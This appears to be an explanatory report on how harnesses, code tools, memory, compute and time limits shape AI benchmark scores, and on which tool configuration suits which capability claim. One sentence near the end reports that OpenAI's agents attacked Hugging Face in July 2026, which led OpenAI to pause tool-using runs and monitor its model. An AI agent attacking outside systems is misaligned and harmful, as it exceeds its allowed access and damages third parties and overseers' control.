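OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) described it as the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The size of the advance would depend on the harness. A score of 100% would be 0.1 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in the Provider Adapter, but 37 points above its score in the Standard harness.

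### Adding a code interpreter

Other harnesses also let the model run code. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of memory separately from that of the code tools. Their harness writes every action and board to a log file, which the model can search with code. They compared it with the same coding agent using the same tools but no log, though that agent could still write its own notes and keep recent boards in view. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

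They then gave GPT-5.5 the log with fewer tools:

| GPT-5.5 on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools | 41.2% |

Python helped the model much more when it also had a complete log, which was of little use if the model could only read it. Some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines, far too many to read. With both, the model could use a program to find every action that had changed its score, or check a theory of the game against everything that had happened so far.

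The log also made the model less dependent on what remained in its context. When the researchers lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, GPT-5.5 with the log scored 44.3%, slightly more than before, while the agent without the log did worse. Both versions did well on games where the current board shows nearly everything. In one maze game with two linked blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

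Fox and colleagues found a similar effect in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the episode. In its first episode, GPT-5.6 did only a little better with the log than without it. The log carried over to later episodes, and after five episodes the model's best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without it.

PRO-LONG's highest ARC-AGI-3 score is 97.4%, for Fable 5 with up to 2,000 actions per game. That score uses the better of up to two attempts at each game. Single attempts averaged 94.6%.

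### Do these harnesses work on new games?

ARC Prize's technical report gives results for an earlier harness from the same Duke University team, which let the model use Python to pick out information from its past actions. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize had asked the researchers to develop their harnesses on three public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. ARC Prize concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three games either, so in this example the harness worked on one new game and failed on another.

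The failure on BP35 also wasn't permanent. PRO-LONG's 97.4% is an average over 25 games, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35% on BP35, even if it scored 100% on the other 24. That run used a newer model and a newer harness, and the researchers already knew the public games.

The developers of Strands Agents, open-source software for building AI agents, claim an even higher score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. They gave Claude Opus 5 a command line, file tools and a log modelled on PRO-LONG's, and report that the model completed every level. Their announcement doesn't mention verification by ARC Prize, which doesn't verify outside developers' scores by default.

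The Strands team compares its result with Opus 5's official 30.16% and concludes that much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness. But the two tests differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The official test had no code tools and used the semi-private games, while the Strands run covered 25 games, the number in the public set. The team says it used the same minimal harness its customers use in production, but the published code also includes a program written specifically to run these games.

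High scores on the public games are weak evidence in any case. ARC Prize has released a "harness" that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

### The dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for. A harness can contain a lot of its designer's understanding of the games, and the score then partly measures that understanding. ARC Prize therefore originally planned to give every model the same short prompt and no tools. It does tell the model in the prompt that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model can leave itself notes. ARC Prize argues that a future system with general intelligence should manage under these conditions.

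OpenAI replies that the official harness removed its models' earlier reasoning between steps. OpenAI trains its models to use that reasoning, and they keep it in ChatGPT and Codex. It recommends comparing models using the settings of the released products.

OpenAI's argument is convincing for retained reasoning and compaction, because neither feature contains any knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are open to all users of a developer's API. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but found it acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them separately.

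The Decoder also reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the shared harness put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. Whether to use a shared harness or each provider's own depends on the claim the score has to support.

Critics have also objected that the Provider Adapter is closed to competitors. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it "inaccessible to rival developers", while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, because anyone can switch these features on for an OpenAI model, but another company can't use them to run its own model. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

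### Is memory part of the model?

The benchmark scores models against human players, so the conditions those people played under are a useful guide. They kept their train of thought from move to move, but had no code interpreter and, according to ARC Prize, no scratch pad. The Standard harness instead discards the model's train of thought after each move and lets it keep written notes. A person playing under those rules would forget their plan after every move unless they had written it down.

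On this comparison, retained reasoning is more like part of the model than an outside aid. It preserves what the model has already worked out, without adding facts about the game or doing calculations. The case for treating compaction as part of the model is weaker, because a developer designed the procedure that shortens the history, but people also remember the gist of a long game and forget most of the individual boards.

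The boundary between model and aid also moves over time. In its technical report, ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the developers' products. Its example is written step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outside researchers applied to a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

The Provider Adapter is therefore the fairer of ARC Prize's two harnesses for comparing models with people. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model with dozens of exact boards in its context remembers them much better than a person could.

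The Standard harness measures a narrower skill that can matter in practice, for example when one agent has to continue another's work from written notes. Astra was unusually good at this. It invented a compact notation for positions, rules and unfinished plans, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". A model that understood the game can still score low in this harness because it kept poor notes.

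PRO-LONG gives a model much more than the human players had. When ARC Prize ran Astra in it, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then separate programs for combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize rightly treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. To compare them with human performance, ARC Prize would have to test people who could also write programs and search a complete record of their moves.

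## How do computing resources and time limits change what is measured?

Memory, processor and time limits can stop a model before it finishes a task it could otherwise solve. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, one Claude model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Time limits can have a larger effect. On a repaired version of the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time.

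### How a brief spike ends a run

Agents in coding tests usually work in a container, an isolated environment that shares a machine with other containers. Two settings control its memory. The *guaranteed allocation* is the memory that the machine reserves for the container. The *hard limit* is the amount of memory use at which the machine kills the container. The container can use more than its guaranteed allocation, up to the hard limit, if the machine has memory to spare.

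Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory. The agent installs a package that needs 1.7 GB, except for one second during unpacking, when it needs 2.1 GB. If both settings are 2 GB, the machine kills the container in that second and the task fails, however good the agent's plan was. With a hard limit of 6 GB, the installation finishes, and the machine would still stop a faulty program that tried to use 20 GB.

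*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's machines treated each task's specified resources as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum, while the leaderboard's provider let containers briefly exceed them. Guo and colleagues note that official submissions must not override the limits on time, processors, memory or storage. But two testers can follow that rule and still enforce the same limits differently.

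### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic then ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap at all. The harness and the tasks stayed the same. Its report gives figures for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
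| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving runs up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

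One example is a task called `bn-fit-modify`, in which the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second group, even if both are equally able to fit the network.

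The change at three times the specification is probably not a sharp threshold. Anthropic tested only six settings and could have missed a small real gain below that level. The specifications also vary in quality, because the task writers based them on their own use of resources. Three times the specification may be barely enough for a task with a very tight one but generous for a task with a looser one.

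The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends specifying guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately, and setting them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their resource settings. This threshold is fairly lenient, because *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A 3-point lead based on one run each can therefore be due to chance even on identical machines.

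### How much of a harness gap is speed?

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares a longer time limit to giving a student more time in an exam. OpenBlock Labs had submitted what looked like the top score, but its agent had 30 minutes for every task, while the limit for most tasks was five. The benchmark's maintainers removed the entry. The agent then returned to first place with the correct limits, so the extra time had not decided the ranking in this case.

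Time limits had a much larger effect in a later study. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Over half of the failed runs on the new version ended because time ran out. (A run that times out can still pass, because the benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind. About 12% of them did.)

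Buchanan and colleagues then raised the agents' time limit to as much as 32 times the normal one. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With the longer limit, the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. So most of Codex's advantage on this benchmark came from speed. Speed might also explain some of the gaps that CAIS measured between the same harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro, but this experiment doesn't test that.

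How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on factors outside the model and the harness. If the servers running the model respond slowly, the agent completes fewer steps before the deadline. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it didn't measure the effect. A limit in tokens avoids this problem.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised success rates by roughly 5% to 10%. Most developers had reported scores with the limits in place, but the published scores for the Qwen models came from runs without them, so comparing these scores directly overstates how well the Qwen models perform relative to the others.

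Timeouts on single commands are a separate limit. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that, in an evaluation with very long tasks, agents started full test suites that took well over 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough. With a ten-minute limit on each command, such an agent would never see the complete result. The harness that Gupta and colleagues built returns the partial output when it can, so the model can see how far the command got.

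### The recalibration of Terminal-Bench

The limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had to leave enough room for a known solution, so where a limit had been too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program needed. This guarantees that the reference solution fits, but an agent may choose another correct approach that needs more.

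Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, based its limits on what agents used. According to Terminal-Bench, the team first ran the tasks with far more time, processors and memory than needed, then chose reasonably low limits that didn't affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, designed the method and ran the experiments. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an article by one of the benchmark's reviewers, says that in tests of version 3.0, agents failed some tasks because they weren't given enough resources to finish.

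The new version has fewer timeouts and errors, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble with both time and output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies, so Sonnet 5's score may still be too low.

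Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 can't show how much the new limits helped, because the team also removed eight of the 74 tasks and fixed 19. Sonnet 5 scored 14.6% on version 3.0 and, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, 12.4% on version 4.0, despite the more generous limits. All the latest models solved two of the removed tasks every time, and removing such easy tasks lowers every model's score. Under Terminal-Bench's versioning rules, testers must rerun the models after any change to an agent's resources.

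With an eight-hour limit, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes in ten minutes from one that needs seven hours, so a buyer who cares about speed also has to look at running times.

### Reading a curve of score against budget

A tester can find out whether a limit affects the score by plotting the score against the budget. Let *T* be the number of tokens the model uses before it solves a task, with *T* infinite if it never does. The score with a budget of *b* tokens is then

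$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } T \le b}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

Suppose a model has 50 million tokens for each of ten tasks. It solves four of them within 1 million tokens, three more within 10 million and none after that. Its score is 40% with a limit of 1 million tokens and 70% with a limit of either 10 million or 50 million. The 1-million limit binds, because a larger budget raises the score, so 40% is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The 10-million limit doesn't bind, because raising it to 50 million leaves the score unchanged.

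One set of long runs is enough to show how the score changes with the token budget, as long as the model doesn't change its behaviour to suit the budget. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might skip some checks and finish one more task within that limit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has plotted performance against token budget for several benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

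Agents also need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This can greatly lower a model's time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when AISI used the larger budget.

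Part of the rise in these curves comes from repeated attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and that in one of the two main conditions the harness showed them whether each answer was right. In the hacking tests, models always learned whether they had succeeded. A real attacker usually knows this too, but someone with an unsolved mathematics problem has nobody to confirm the answer, so the curve without feedback is the better guide for them.

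McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or a timeout can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that the model has reached its limit. For instance, if the harness stops every run after 100 steps, a larger token budget may change nothing. The tester should therefore check why the failed runs ended. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, its time horizon barely moved, so the token limit probably wasn't what held it back. In the longest runs by Buchanan and colleagues, few timeouts remained except with the small Qwen models, so the other models' remaining failures mostly had causes other than time.

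### When is a tight limit part of the job?

Some tasks only make sense with a resource limit, because staying within it is part of the job. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), agents have to make a group of connected programs respond faster. They may merge or split the programs, but they must stay within the original total processor and memory budget. Without this rule, an agent could get a good score by adding hardware.

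A resource limit is a fault in the test when it makes a valid solution fail for a reason that users wouldn't encounter. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the container reported too many processor cores to a build program. Build programs often start one process per core, and here the parallel processes ran out of memory. The developer Z.ai fixed this and other faults in the task environments, and reported that the fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

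How much an installation failure on `bn-fit-modify` should count depends on the user's hardware. Someone with an ordinary laptop can install the data science packages, so the failure is weak evidence about how useful the model would be to them. On a small device with very little memory, the user would face the same failure, and a model that chose a method needing less memory would deserve the higher score.

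An agent can plan around a limit only if it knows about it. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, states in the prompt that the container has four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. But the test doesn't enforce the memory limit, so an agent that stays below 8 GB may score lower than one that ignores the limit.

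Scores also depend on how testers count crashes and other technical failures, as in Starace's GAIA study. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever its cause. This prevents testers from improving a score by discarding bad runs, but it also lowers the model's score when the testers' machines are at fault. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by an outside service or the testers' own infrastructure. If the agent used too much memory, the run still counts, and the benchmark scores whatever the agent had submitted. This is the better rule when the logs show what caused the crash. A brief spike above a hard memory limit is harder to classify, because the agent used the memory but the tester chose to leave no headroom.

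## Which tool configuration should a capability claim rest on?

The right configuration depends on the claim. A comparison of two models should use the same harness for both, while a buyer needs a score for the product as sold. A claim that criminals couldn't use a model for some purpose should rest on tests with the strongest tools criminals could put together. A claim that a model beats people should rest on tests under conditions close to those the people had. Showing that a model can do a task is much easier than showing that it can't, because one genuine success is enough, while a failure may only mean that the model had the wrong tools.

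### Four reference configurations

| Configuration | What the model gets | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum | One harness and the same few tools for every model | Model A does better than model B under these conditions |
| As deployed | The tools and settings that users of the released product have | A customer can get this work done with the product today |
| Maximal, for a specified actor | The strongest tools and settings that this actor could realistically assemble | This actor could, or couldn't, do this with the model |
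| Matched to people | The tools and time that a human comparison group had | The model does this task better than these people did |

The best argument for the shared minimum is that it rules out unequal tools as the reason for a difference between two models. It's also fairly easy to repeat when a new model comes out. Epoch AI considers a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test. It recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

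The main objection to identical test conditions is that they can still favour one model. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface between the harness and the model can matter too. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one that most providers support. A tester who used the common interface for every model could badly understate the ability of MiniMax's model.

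Testers can reduce this problem by averaging each model's scores over several shared harnesses. Hardy and colleagues' formula for how reliably a test ranks models divides the variance from model-harness interaction by the number of harnesses. The researchers also estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

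The best argument for an as-deployed score is that it describes a system people actually use. GPT-5.4 nano scores nearly as high as GPT-5.4 in Codex, and someone choosing a model for Codex should care about that even if the harness is the only reason. Hardy and colleagues call the fit between model and harness "signal when selecting a deployable system, but error when ranking models". The main objection is that the product keeps changing. The product also rarely has a single configuration, because free users, paying users and programmers may have different tools. Anyone making an as-deployed claim therefore needs to name the product, the plan and the date.

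The argument for the maximal configuration is that attackers don't have to use the developer's harness. If a safety test leaves out a tool that attackers could easily add, the developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The main objection is that testers have to guess what an attacker could assemble. A student working alone and a state intelligence agency differ in money, skill and patience, so "maximal" means little until the tester specifies the attacker. For example, a success that took 50 million tokens per task is weak evidence of what someone who can afford only one million could do.

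Giving the model the same tools as a human group lets readers compare their scores. A score of 40% could be poor or remarkable, depending on what people manage under similar conditions. But the same tools don't help a model and a person equally. A model can read far more search results in an hour than a person, while a person may be much better at noticing an unreliable source.

### Capability as a maximum

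Suppose the model and the tasks stay the same and only the tools, harness and environment change. Let *k* be one such configuration and *S*(*k*) the model's true score with it, meaning the average over endlessly many runs on tasks of the same kind. If $K_A$ is the set of configurations that actor *A* can assemble, the model's capability for that actor is

$$C_A = \max_{k \in K_A} S(k).$$

The definition uses the maximum because the actor can leave out any tool that lowers performance. Access to an extra tool therefore can't lower $C_A$, even if using the tool lowers a test score. On the Omni-MATH problems, GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% without code and 60.0% with it. If those were its true scores, its capability for a user who could choose either setup would be 68.4%.

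To reach $C_A$, the actor has to know which configuration is best. A user who left the interpreter on would get 60.0%, so $C_A$ is an upper limit on what the actor could get from the model and may be a poor forecast of the actual result.

An actor can also combine configurations. In the repaired CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved at most 89.7% of the tasks in any one harness, but it solved every task in at least one of the three. Someone who could recognise a correct result could run all three and keep the one that worked. Someone who couldn't would have three answers and no way to choose between them. (Part of this gain would come simply from having three attempts.)

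If a tester runs a configuration that the actor could assemble, then by definition its true score is a lower bound on the actor's capability (*S*(*k*) ≤ $C_A$). That bound can be too low to be useful. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 of 100 hidden-rule problems at depth 127. It would be correct to say that anyone with a code interpreter could get the model to solve at least 3%, but with code it solved 50 of 50.

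Setting an upper bound is much harder, because the tester has to rule out every configuration in $K_A$, including ones nobody has thought of. In practice, the tester tries the few that seem strongest and adds a safety margin for the rest.

### When one test gives no lower bound

A test score isn't a lower bound on what an actor can do with a model if that actor couldn't have set up the tested configuration. For example, some of AISI's scores depend on a grader that told the model whether each answer was right, and a mathematician with an unsolved problem has no such grader.

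The bound also fails when test answers have leaked. Tongyi Deep Research found some leaked answers to MedMCQA's medical questions, so its score overstates its demonstrated ability to help a doctor with a new case.

Scores are also noisy. On 100 tasks, a score near 50% or 60% has a *standard error* (the typical size of the chance error) of about 5 points. If a model scores 60% on one such test, a tester who wants to be right 95% of the time can claim only that its true score is at least 60 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 52%.

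Noise does more damage when the tester tries several configurations and reports the best. Suppose five configurations all have a true score of 50%, and the tester runs each on its own 100 tasks. Each measured score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, and the errors are independent. The expected best score among *n* such configurations is approximately

$$50 + 5c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the average value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws, $c_5$ ≈ 1.163, so the expected best score is about 55.8%.

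| Configurations tried | Expected best score, if all have a true score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% |
| 5 | 55.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 59.3% |

The five harnesses are equally good, but choosing the one with the highest score seems to gain almost 6 points. A 95% lower bound calculated from that score is also misleading, because it lies above the true 50% in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of cases instead of 5%.

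Testers usually run every configuration on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all five scores about equally. If half of the error variance is shared like this, the expected excess falls from 5.8 points to about 4.1. The excess is also usually smaller when one configuration is much better than the others, because luck then rarely decides which one scores highest.

The tester can correct the bias by picking the winner on the first 100 tasks, running only the winner on 100 new ones and reporting the second score. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the expected second score is 50%. The second test adds 100 runs to the original 500. Averaging the two scores would leave half of the bias, with an expected result of 52.9%.

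If new tasks aren't available, the tester can choose the configuration on 50 of the original tasks and report its score on the other 50. The standard error of the reported score then rises from 5 points to about 7, and the tester is more likely to choose a configuration that isn't the best. In either case, the second set provides an independent check only once. If the developers see the result, adjust the harness and run the same tasks again, they are using those tasks to choose the configuration.

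Fresh tasks don't remove every error. A model with web access can still find leaked answers to the new tasks, and the tester may have missed the actor's best configuration. Selecting the luckiest score makes the reported maximum too high, but correcting for that doesn't account for untested configurations that could have scored higher. A tester who has corrected only for luck should therefore still treat the result as a lower bound.

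### What official and developer documents require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter has explicit requirements for *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text.

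Appendix 3.2 of the Code has two minimum requirements. Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", which calls for something close to the maximal configuration. They must also test the model as people are likely to use it, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", which is the as-deployed configuration. This second requirement covers integrations that are planned or under consideration. It also covers integrations already in use for similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model. A company that sells a bare model but knows that comparable models run inside coding agents would probably have to test its model in one.

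The first requirement is weak because developers write the risk scenarios themselves. A developer whose scenario has an unskilled attacker with little money can satisfy it with modest tools. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring independent outside evaluators in most cases. It also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate what the adversary in the company's threat model could get out of an AI model "with the best presently-available scaffolds" and the most capable settings. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should also account for further training (fine-tuning) that an attacker could do.

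The phrase "best presently-available" doesn't specify who the harness is available to. One of the framework's thresholds concerns "novice" actors with only a basic technical background. A novice can download a public harness, but couldn't build a private one that took experts months. Testing with the better harness is the cautious choice for a safety decision, but the result would be a poor estimate of what a novice could do now.

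| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tools the tests should match | Misuse actors and the expected use context | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model |
| How to treat the risk of a low estimate | Include a safety margin | Treat one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" |
| Tool changes that call for reassessment | "access to additional tools" | "significant new features" |

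OpenAI justifies its lower-bound wording by saying that harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving. This is right about tools, but it doesn't address leaked answers or lucky configurations, which can make a score too high. The Code at least requires tests to be valid and reproducible.

The current wording could soon change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements, repeats the lower-bound principle. When OpenAI (2026) released it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would evolve to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in.

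Some of OpenAI's capability thresholds also include tools. Under one of the two criteria for the Critical level in cybersecurity, "a tool-augmented model" must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A test without tools can't show that a model meets this criterion. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* explained that the model could do this "with the right tools and access". News coverage that omits those words makes the claim seem to be about the model alone.

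The company that develops a model sometimes has the strongest tools. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It now monitors all use of Astra with tools. An agent in a research cluster may have more computing power and access to internal systems than any customer, so a test that matched only the configurations available to attackers and customers could miss the one with the most access.

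Developers' test reports often describe computing limits as well as tools. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and some weapons-related results that count a success in any of five attempts. Both probably bring a test closer to what a patient attacker could do. But judging whether a test drew out the model's full ability also requires knowing which tools the model had in those attempts.

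Evaluators outside the companies have tended to choose configurations that suit their own purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute calls for shared elicitation practices, including "common tools" and "shared norms", and offers a checklist. METR uses two general harnesses, which is close to a shared minimum, and compared them with Claude Code and Codex to check whether they held the models back. CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, restricts internet access to prevent contamination, which makes its tests somewhat less realistic.

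### How long does a score stay current?

A model can become more capable for its users without changing, because $K_A$ grows whenever someone releases a useful tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.7% on CritPt by itself and nearly twice as much in Hugging Face's physics-intern harness. Once that harness was available, 17.7% understated what a physicist could get from Gemini.

When a developer adds tools to its own product, it at least has a clear point at which to test again. Under the Code, if a deliberate change makes the earlier safety justification doubtful, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. OpenAI's framework also covers changed deployments to which the old assessment no longer reasonably applies.

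Tools from other firms arrive without such a moment. The Code suggests watching places such as software repositories, public forums and social media to learn how people are using a model. It also requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Because an outside harness can nearly double a score between reports, monitoring probably matters more than the fixed schedule.

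A maximal score may describe a system nobody builds. A company may be able to combine nine agent roles, a huge token budget and repeated attempts, but the result may be too slow or expensive to sell. Using such a score to predict what customers will do next month would be a mistake.

A maximal score can still be a useful early warning. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up in developers' products. If they do, today's maximal score may be a fair guess at a later as-deployed score, provided the gain came from general tools and not from a harness made for the test.

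### What tools did the people have?

The original 2023 GPQA study compared subject experts with skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent over half an hour per question on average. They got 34% right on four-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

A model that scores 77% on GPQA without tools has clearly beaten these people, and the result is more impressive because the model had less help than they did. Giving the model web search would make the tools more equal, but it would also let the model find copies of the test that didn't exist when the people took it.

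The choice of questions also affects the comparison. GPQA Diamond keeps only questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection, rather than their tools, makes the non-experts score lower on Diamond than on GPQA as a whole. It is the same kind of selection bias as reporting the best of five configurations, except that it lowers the non-experts' score.

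LiveBrowseComp has a milder version of this problem. Most of the agents beat its human testers, who had only web search, but the researchers had already rejected the questions that people solved quickly. They did not similarly filter out questions that agents find easy. The agents' advantage on unfiltered questions might well be smaller.

In other tests, the human participants have fewer tools than the model could have. AIME contestants and ARC-AGI-3's testers could not run code, so a model's score without a code interpreter is better for comparing it with them.

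The comparison group can be hypothetical. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The imagined novice can use a search engine but not today's chatbots. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would be compared with a person using last year's model. Each improvement might then look small, even after the combined improvement had become dangerous.

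Comparing a model with a fixed 2021 baseline can exaggerate how much difference one more model would make today, because a novice in 2026 can already use other AI systems. OpenAI treats that as a separate question and considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

An employer can't learn from any of these comparisons whether a model could do a worker's job. The worker may have company files, specialist software, colleagues and an AI assistant. To support the claim that a model could do the job, a comparison needs to give the human group its normal tools and the model the tools the employer would give it.

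## How can an evaluator choose, check and report a tool configuration?

An evaluator should choose the configuration to fit the claim and run a short pilot before the real test, because a broken tool and a weak model can produce the same score. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim.
2. List what the intended user or actor has.
3. Fix the configuration.
4. Pilot it on a few tasks.
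5. Inspect the failures.
6. Run ablations to find out what each tool contributes.
7. Report the configuration along with the score.

Suppose an accounting firm is thinking of buying an agent that answers questions about its clients' accounts. The agent can use a spreadsheet program, a Python interpreter and a search tool for a document store, which holds each client's contracts, board papers and past reports. (All figures for this example are invented.)

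### From a claim to a configuration

"The agent is good at accounting" is too vague to test. The firm could instead claim that its staff, using the product as sold in October 2026, would get correct answers to at least two-thirds of their routine questions. This claim is about the as-deployed configuration, so the test should use the product's own harness and tools.

Next, the evaluator lists what the staff have: each client's workbook, the document store and a server that runs Python without internet access. The evaluator also notes that the staff will wait up to 20 minutes for an answer. The staff don't have the tax database that the vendor used in its demonstration, so the evaluator leaves it out of the test.

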